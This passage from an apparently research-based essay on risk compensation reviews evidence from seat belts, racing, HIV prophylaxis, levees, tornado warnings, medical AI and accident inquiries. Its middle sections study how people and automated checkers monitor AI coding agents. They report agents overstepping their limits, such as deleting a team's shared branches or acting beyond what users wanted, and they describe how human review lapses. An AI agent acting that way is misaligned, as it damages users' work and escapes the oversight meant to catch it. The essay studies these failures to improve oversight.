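Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original results and added 22 years of data. Laws with this stronger enforcement were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer occupant deaths, and the rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was no longer statistically significant. A few other versions of their analysis, mostly those that gave populous states more weight, did show more deaths outside cars. These exceptions are compatible with modest compensation, but not with Peltzman's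 full offset.

Some other safety devices have done less well than seat belts. Maheshri and Winston cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. The study found that these devices had no statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, which does not establish that the effect was zero.

### Racing drivers

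Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found clearer compensation in records from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Sobel told Insurance Journal that they could follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). Accidents rose while injuries fell, so riskier driving offset part, but not all, of the safety gain.

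According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), Andrew Maness studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8 percent. If a 1 percent rise in recklessness cancels a 1 percent gain in safety, which is a rough assumption, recklessness offset at most about two-fifths of the gain.

Protecting one group may increase the risk to others. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that a major racing safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, although Econlib reports that the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Drivers have little reason to consider the risk to mechanics when deciding how hard to race.

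The closest case to a full offset comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Sobel and Nesbit think that compensation is hard to find on ordinary roads because researchers have had to use aggregate accident data, which obscure it. If so, it may be common but poorly measured. The other proposed reason is that ordinary drivers gain less from taking risks. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains that racing drivers have reasons to take more risk when their cars protect them better. Braking later may win them a race, but it saves a commuter only a second or two. This fits Trammell's argument that compensation is larger where people are holding back more for safety.

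Both reasons may be right, but the seat-belt figures weigh against measurement as the whole explanation. They are also aggregate, yet they are precise enough to have revealed a full offset. AI developers in a close race may have incentives more like those of racing drivers than commuters, though this is only an analogy.

### Drugs that prevent HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people take to avoid catching HIV. It does not protect them from syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia, so if people on PrEP stop using condoms, they should catch those infections more often. Researchers can therefore use those infections to look for risk compensation, as they use pedestrian deaths in studies of road safety.

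The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women at 11 sites on four continents between 2007 and 2009, and randomly assigned them to PrEP or a placebo. PrEP cut HIV infections by 44 percent overall and by 92 percent among participants with detectable levels of the drug. New cases of syphilis fell in both groups, from about 6 per 100 people in the first year to about 4 in the third.

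But the trial was blinded, meaning participants did not know which pill they were taking. Those on PrEP had no more reason to take risks than those on the placebo, so comparing the two groups could not reveal compensation. In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (2013), Marcus, Glidden and colleagues compared participants by which pill they believed they were taking. Twelve weeks in, 553 thought they were on PrEP, 223 thought they were on the placebo, and 1,429 did not know.

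Marcus and colleagues studied participants who reported no receptive anal sex without a condom when they joined. Those who believed they were on PrEP were no more likely to start having it than those who believed they were on the placebo (risk ratio 0.9, 95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). The result was similar for those who also thought PrEP was highly effective.

Participants who later believed they were protected had reported more partners than the comparison group before taking any pills, an average of 12.8 in three months against 7.7. If Marcus and colleagues had looked only at behaviour during the trial, they might have mistaken this difference for an effect of feeling protected.

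This is good evidence against a large effect in the trial, but weaker evidence about people who know they are protected. Nearly two-thirds of participants were unsure which pill they had, and only about a quarter rated PrEP as highly effective. All participants received monthly counselling on reducing risk. The range is also consistent with an increase of up to 40 percent.

An open trial in Britain tested risk compensation more directly, because the men knew which group they were in. Researchers gave PrEP immediately to some men and later to others. Jenness, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation*, cite the trial as evidence that some men compensated, since 21 percent of the immediate group reported a higher-risk form of condomless sex, against 12 percent of those still waiting. Some men do seem to have changed their behaviour,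 but the trial found no corresponding difference in other sexually transmitted infections.

After health services began to offer PrEP widely, researchers could study users who knew what they were taking, but no longer with random assignment. In *Questioning risk compensation*, von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) followed 1,326 users in the Copenhagen region from 2019 to 2022. Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis rose from 35 per 100 people a year before they started PrEP to 81 while they were on it.

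Part of this rise came from testing. Users had check-ups every three to six months and took about three times as many tests while on PrEP as before. After adjustment for testing and age, the increase was 35 percent. The adjustment may be too large for some infections. Genital gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms, so routine tests reveal few extra cases, yet its unadjusted rate rose by 66 percent. The adjustment turned that rise into a 34 percent fall, an estimate that von Schreeb and colleagues warn may be falsely low.

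Von Schreeb and colleagues' main argument against compensation was timing. Infections began to rise 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP, which suggests that people look for protection when they are already taking more risks. But a recent infection was one of the criteria for getting PrEP in Denmark, so the rules would produce some rise before the start even if nobody's behaviour had changed. When the researchers left out the six months before each person started, the adjusted increase was 91 percent instead of 35. They think the true increase lies between the two. Some people may also have become less careful once they expected to get PrEP, much as Swedes planned to keep less distance after reading about coming vaccines.

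The Danish figures therefore show that PrEP users caught more infections, but not that PrEP caused the increase. Von Schreeb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the increase "is not indicative of risk compensation", since its early timing is compatible with both risk compensation and people seeking help at a risky time.

Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina (2019), in *Give PrEP a chance*, explain why nobody has settled whether people take more risks when they believe they are protected. A decisive trial would have to persuade one group that a protection works and another that it doesn't, which would be unethical. They also object that researchers use "risk compensation" for any change in sexual behaviour, when the important question is whether the change reduces how much HIV PrEP prevents.

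Jenness and colleagues tested that question in a simulation of American men. With no change in condom use, PrEP prevented 33.3 percent of HIV infections over ten years. If every user gave up condoms, including those who didn't take their pills, it still prevented 25.4 percent, so even this extreme change cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit. When only the men who took their pills fairly reliably gave up condoms, the benefit did not shrink, partly because more condomless sex made more men eligible for PrEP. These results come from a model rather than health records, but they show how a large change in precautions can have a small effect on the outcome when the new protection is strong.

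### Levees and building on flood plains

Protection can also draw more people towards a hazard. The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that flood defences encourage people to build on land that will flood badly if the defences fail. Researchers now call this the levee effect, after the embankments that hold back rivers.

Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and the town behind it then grows tenfold. Each house is ten times safer, but the average yearly damage is the same as before, and each flood ruins ten times as many houses. This can happen without anyone in the town becoming careless. A good evaluation of the pump software could have a similar effect by attracting more utilities, even if every engineer kept checking as before.

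*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) compares two towns and two rural areas with different levels of protection. Population density had grown most where protection was best. When the river flooded in 2017, death rates were lower in the less protected areas, which fits the idea that protected residents prepare less.

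Four areas and one flood are thin evidence, however, and engineers may have chosen to protect places that were already growing. The size of any offset also depends on where the newcomers would otherwise have lived. If they would have settled on an unprotected flood plain, the levee may have made them safer.

### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings can be used to test the effects of alarm rather than reassurance. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area. They therefore provide a broader test than Hurricane Bertha of whether false alarms make later warnings less effective.

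Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms, controlling for the tornado's strength and other influences on casualties. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

The records count deaths but don't show what people believed about warnings, and surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to protect themselves. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found no such relationship.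 In both studies, people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate in their county. If false alarms do lead to more deaths, people may be reacting to a few memorable ones rather than to the overall rate. Alternatively, areas with more false alarms may differ from others in some way that Simmons and Sutter did not measure.

Sheltering from a tornado does not stop it, so residents can see afterwards whether the warning was right. People cannot check a self-negating forecast like the one about the pumps in this way, so distrust could build up faster than it does with tornado warnings.

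### Full offset and partial offset

Accident records count against the general claim that people offset the whole of a safety gain by taking more risk. The strongest form of this claim is Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which Rojas Castro and colleagues compare to a thermostat. Maheshri and Winston report that the American road death rate fell by about 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010, or about 94 percent in total. It would not have fallen this far if drivers had been aiming for a fixed risk per mile. A defender of the theory could reply that the target fell as people grew richer, or that people aim for a fixed risk per year and drove further. But researchers cannot test the theory if they can infer the target only from the deaths it is supposed to explain.

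Partial compensation has more support, especially where people gain a lot by taking more risk. People can also respond to protection by taking more care. Cohen and Einav's comparison within states, for example, is consistent with drivers becoming more careful once they wore belts, although the effect did not hold in their better test. The website Science Serving Society uses the neutral term "human behavior feedback" instead of "compensation", because "compensation" suggests a narrower range of reactions than researchers have observed and implies that they know the cause.

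These records mostly concern devices that really did protect people, so a partial offset still left them safer.

| Domain | Share of the safety gain offset | Strength of the design |
|---|---|---|
| US car standards, 1960s | About all, according to Peltzman; little or none in a re-estimate | Weak: national totals, sensitive to method |
| US seat-belt laws | None detected; added deaths outside cars could cancel about a fifth | Strong: laws at different dates, results reproduced with later data |
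| NASCAR | Partial, perhaps up to two-fifths | Moderate: good records, unusual incentives |
| Formula One, 1963–1973 | About all | Moderate to weak: one sport, one decade |
| PrEP, blinded trial | None detected | Strong on the drug, weaker on belief, which was not random |
| PrEP, informed users | Unknown for HIV; about a quarter in an extreme simulation | Moderate for the open trial, weak for before-and-after records |
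| Levees | Unknown; could exceed the whole gain if enough people move in | Weak: few places, and protection may follow growth |
| Tornado false alarms | Not applicable; 12–29% more deaths per standard deviation | Moderate: many tornadoes, but conflicting evidence on behaviour |

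## How closely people check AI systems they have come to trust

Unlike seat belts, many precautions around AI systems work only if someone is paying attention, because they rely on a person to read what the system proposes and stop anything dangerous. Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works.

Most of the recent evidence on AI comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of them ask permission before running a risky command, much as the pump company's agent needs an engineer to approve each update.

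### A planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work with the company's agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers rejected the command 13.6 percent of the time. An automatic checker, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

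The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate did not change with session length.

The experiment can't establish that growing trust caused that decline, although it may have. The testers may have been tired, or in the habit of clicking "approve", without believing anything new about the agent. They may also have concluded from fifty harmless prompts that the next would be harmless too. That belief would have come from experience rather than a safety claim, because nobody told any group of testers that the agent was safe. To test reassurance, the experimenters would have had to tell some testers that the agent had passed a safety evaluation. Anthropic also doesn't report choosing the moment of the swap at random. People who approve quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have contained more people who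 approved quickly from the start.

Even the early testers missed five in six dangerous commands, so most of the failure came before any decline. They were working in a test environment on projects that were not their own, and a developer whose own files were at stake might look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try to do well.

Anthropic also had a product to justify, since it published the result in the article announcing that the checker would become the default for most of its subscribers. This is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but a fair comparison also requires the number of harmless commands the checker would have blocked in the same sessions, which is missing. That number matters because a checker that blocked everything would have caught 100 percent.

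An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give both error rates for an earlier version of the checker. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

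The published counts from the experiment also show how far the testers and the checker made the same mistakes:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker alone. The testers rejected about 15 percent of the commands that the checker caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands were less obviously dangerous. A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

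### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Anthropic found that people approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use. That alone is not evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 in 100 commands were harmless. But people reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

A developer may reject a plan just because she wants a different design, so the two figures don't measure the same kind of caution. But the figures suggest that people still exercise judgement where they think it matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides similar evidence. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

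Approving an agent's plan and then letting its commands run unchecked is a sensible way to get good software, but it works less well as a safeguard, because a harmless plan can contain a harmful step. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work on a project, and the agent began deleting the shared copies as well as the user's own. Someone who approved the plan and didn't check the commands would have lost both.

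Many developers had already stopped reading commands. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Even people who read approval prompts can miss what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and judged that weak review by users had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. These counts link weak checking to actual damage, but they don't show how much automatic approval adds to the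 risk, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan compared three ways of asking people to authorize an AI agent's actions. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, a second decided only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them, and a third wrote four standing rules in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the standing rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked. In this simulation with 113 participants, writing rules beforehand therefore did not make up for people's inattention.

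Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. These people said that how closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the time pressure and what an action could damage. Trust therefore seems to be only one of several influences on checking, and we cannot tell from a falling rejection rate which of them caused it.

### Lost vigilance or better-placed vigilance

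Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users let an agent run without manual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. New users let the agent run this way in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's instructions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

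The higher interruption rate is weaker evidence that people are watching closely than it seems. Someone who approves every step can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. An agent that runs without prompts also tends to do more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. And the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who started.

The reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Dangerous actions may simply be rare, since Anthropic classed only 0.8 percent of the actions taken through its public API as irreversible. But an interruption comes after an action has begun, so although it can prevent hours of misdirected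 work, it is usually too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

Experienced users therefore seem to have shifted their attention from the single command that can't be undone to the direction of the work, where it is probably more useful for most purposes. The February study does not settle whether they are less safe overall, which depends on how often such commands occur.

A newer survey is less encouraging, because it found little link between how carefully developers reviewed agents' code and how closely they reviewed the commands that produced it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 percent,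 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found no significant association in any of 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard. If developers were only moving their vigilance elsewhere, those who gave agents more freedom should have had more safeguards in place. They did, however, approve more actions without close review. The survey used self-reports from volunteers and may have missed informal habits, such as keeping the agent away from important files. Still, it is the most direct test of whether developers are only moving their vigilance elsewhere, and the result is evidence against that explanation.

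Developers who knew of problems with agents were not more careful either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Carelessness may also cause some of the incidents that people know about. The survey therefore shows that knowing about a danger is not enough to make developers check the next prompt, but not that warnings make them careless. This is what one would expect from the fear-appeal experiments, since reviewing permission prompts means repeating the same act hundreds of times.

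### Drivers using partial automation

Some cars steer and brake for themselves but require the driver to stay ready to take over, which involves the same uneventful watching. In a trial reported in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had ten volunteers drive a Volvo with such a system for about a month. By the end, the volunteers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as taking both hands off the wheel or turning to their phones.

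These drivers had spent weeks with a car that steered well and, like the testers, had no new safety claim to react to. The trial was also too small to measure crashes, and a driver whose hands are off the wheel may still be watching the road.

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive with reminders. In a later trial by the same institute, published in 2024, 14 people drove Teslas for a month and learned the timing of the reminders well enough to stop them escalating, but kept doing other things in between. A permission prompt has the same weakness, because it records that somebody clicked, and people can learn to click without reading.

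### Endoscopists with and without AI

Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the clinics introduced the system and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

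With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which is higher than on days without it but no higher than before the clinics had AI. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the doctors' loss of vigilance cancelled out the tool's entire benefit.

There are good reasons to treat this finding with caution. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and performed nearly twice as many examinations as before. The patients examined without AI were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the decline, but busier doctors, or patients who were healthier in ways the records don't capture, could lower the rate both with and without AI. The decline was also largest in the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, which would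 happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the growths of most concern, stayed the same at about 0.06 per examination.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors were not simply relying on it as a safety net, because they knew when it was off. They would have had to lose some skill, or the habit of searching hard. A mammography experiment by Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman comes closer to a test of reassurance. Budzyń and colleagues, who cite it, report that readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support, so the expectation of help lowered performance there, rather than long use of it.

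Newer studies of colonoscopy have not found the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
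|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, but the experienced doctors' results are also consistent with a fall to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of attention may last only as long as people keep using the tool. If so, it would be a problem for every clinic that uses AI part of the time, but little threat to doctors' underlying skill.

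Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced, and the doctors who already detected the most kept improving. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors might have improved over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence for lasting harm is therefore thin, but a temporary loss of attention remains plausible.

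### Replacing a weak human check with a stronger automatic one

If people check badly and keep getting worse, the obvious remedy is to have a machine do the checking. In the planted-command experiment, using the automated checker instead of the testers would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 910 to 116.

When developers review less because a checker now does the reviewing, the effect is closer to crowding out than to risk compensation. Risk compensation begins when they feel safer and let the agent do more dangerous things, such as working overnight or near live systems. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as one of the checker's benefits and names a company that uses the checker to run research agents overnight.

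Developers who check as poorly as the testers did would have to expose themselves to almost eight times as many dangerous commands to cancel the whole gain from the checker. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted the checker submit about 25 percent more packages of code changes. If dangerous commands rose in the same proportion, the extra exposure would cancel about 4 percent of the gain. That calculation leaves out any move to riskier tasks, and the users who adopted the checker may already have been more productive.

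For people who check well, it can be a bad exchange at once. Anthropic's earlier article concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action the checker is "arguably a regression". The pump engineers, at their best, are such people. The table applies the rates from the experiment to their updates, one in 1,000 of them harmful, and assumes that people and the checker miss different ones:

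| Who checks the updates | Harmful updates caught | Updates that do damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| People as inattentive as the testers | 13.6% | 1 in 1,200 |
| The checker alone | 89% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Careful engineers alone | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| The checker and careful engineers | 99.5% | 1 in 180,000 |
| The checker and engineers who catch half | 94.5% | 1 in 18,000 |

The checker makes the pumps nine times as safe if the engineers stay careful. If they relax until they catch fewer than about 55 percent of faulty updates, the utilities are worse off than without the checker. A smaller drop in care would be enough to make them worse off if the engineers and the checker tended to miss the same updates, as the testers and the checker did.

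Outcomes in real use favour the checker, at least among flagged sessions. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the checker. Sessions with the checker would still be more harmful overall if the safety system flagged them more than about 2.6 times as often as sessions with manual approval. Users also chose their own settings, and those who chose the checker may have done different work.

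The checker also does not remove people entirely, because it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The AI reviewer in Yan's experiment referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so those actions went ahead in that group only if a person approved them. People might pay more attention to prompts when they see fewer of them, or they might have stopped following what the agent is doing by the time one appears. The planted-command experiment did not test which of these happens.

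Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Under that advice, developers whose mistakes could cause physical, medical or operational harm would have to review the most. But the 65 such developers in Wu and colleagues' survey reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

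## Accident investigations in which reassurance came first

Surveys and experiments rarely trace a reassuring claim from the person who makes it to the people harmed when it proves wrong. Inquiries into major accidents sometimes can, because investigators read internal memos and question the people involved. But the investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easy to see complacency in decisions that looked ordinary at the time.

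### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the engineers had not expected the gas to touch them. After the shuttle program's second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

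According to the *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA and the rocket's maker, Morton Thiokol, responded to further O-ring damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable. In 1984 they calculated that a ring could erode by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches, and managers approved the next flight on that margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 0.171 inches, when the predicted maximum was 0.070. This triggered a formal launch constraint, which managers then waived six times in a row.

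Before the *Challenger* accident, NASA officials took earlier successful flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence for the managers' figure, since even at 1 in 100 a run of 24 successes would happen 79 percent of the time. The damage to sealing rings on some of those flights was better evidence, and it suggested danger. Officials claimed a "safety factor of three" because the gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail. Feynman answered that a bridge whose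 beam has cracked a third of the way through has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. In discussing temperature, managers looked only at the flights with damage and saw no pattern. The undamaged flights make the pattern plain:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights with heat damage to O-rings | Flights without |
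|---|---:|---:|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that all four of the coldest flights were among the seven damaged ones. The Commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F.

NASA had also weakened its precautions more generally. In late 1982, after four test flights, it declared the shuttle "operational". Its safety offices then lost staff while the number of flights rose. In March 1983 NASA stopped requiring project managers to report most safety problems to the level above, and the official who had proposed the change later said the old rules were not productive in the operational phase. The Rogers Commission inferred that NASA had thought routine flights would need less safety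 work, but it called this only the "apparent reason" and also blamed pressure from the flight schedule. This part of the *Challenger* record comes closest to showing that a safety claim reduced precautions at a known date.

The cuts mattered because they kept concerns from reaching the people who made the final decision to launch. Those people did not know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known everything.

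One precaution, a leak test, probably made the rings less safe. Technicians pumped air into the joints, and in 1984 they doubled the pressure to make the test more reliable. The air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, so hot gas could reach them. The joints between rocket segments were damaged on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth on.

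The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the accident, called its central process the *normalization of deviance*. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes the standard. This doesn't require anyone to be reckless, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe. Unlike in the trade-offs of risk compensation, people don't notice that they are accepting more risk.

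### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, because leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe. It exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board.

When Nimrod XV230 was lost, the Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the aircraft that had been finished eighteen months earlier. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave criticised the safety case for leaving 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and for failing to assess the relevant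 fire hazard properly, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

Three organisations might have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that the ministry accepted it with little challenge. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was there to give independent advice, but The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that a QinetiQ employee either signed off BAE's reports without reading them or approved others doing so. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a later speech to the oil industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) said officials had assumed they could relax once they had outsourced the safety case. This is an example of crowding out, made worse because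 the work people were relying on had barely been done.

It is less clear that the safety case caused anyone to drop a precaution they would otherwise have kept, because budget cuts and reorganisation explain the weaker oversight at least as well as reassurance does. Between 1998 and 2006 the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF, ended full airworthiness audits and told its logistics organisation to cut costs by a fifth. Much of this happened before the safety case was finished. The inquiry's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* traces these changes to a defence review and the savings that followed. A team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as emotive "crew-room level" comment.

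The assumption that the Nimrod was safe mainly weakened the safety case itself. The people preparing it searched badly for hazards because they did not expect to find any. The hot pipe would have been a fire risk even without a safety case, but Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would have identified the risk and prevented the loss. The harm done by this safety case therefore depends on whether the ministry would have commissioned better work without it.

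### L'Aquila

In the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official reassured the public directly. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and an amateur was alarming residents by predicting a large earthquake. A stronger tremor, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March 2009, and a national commission of experts met in the city the next day.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told the media that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. RenewEconomy's *Scientists found guilty for L’Aquila earthquake deaths… but why?* recounts that when a journalist suggested a glass of wine, De Bernardinis agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

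The argument about energy was wrong. Each extra unit of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the tremor of 30 March released roughly one two-thousandth as much as the earthquake that followed. The scientists on the commission had been careful not to rule out a major earthquake, but none of them corrected De Bernardinis, according to The Conversation's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists freed but political lessons remain*.

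Relatives of the victims testified that the reassurance changed what people did. On 30 March the lawyer Maurizio Cora made his daughter leave the house even though she had a fever of 39°C. When the tremors returned on the night of 5 April, the family stayed inside, and he lost his wife and two daughters. Guido Fioravanti, whose parents died, said that on other occasions they would have fled, but that night they remembered what the commission had said. The prosecution argued that the message led at least 29 residents to stay indoors after two tremors in the hours before the earthquake. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the prosecution's evidence for this link came mainly from an expert report by the anthropologist Antonello Ciccozzi. The trial judge accepted the link for 29 deaths and four injuries.

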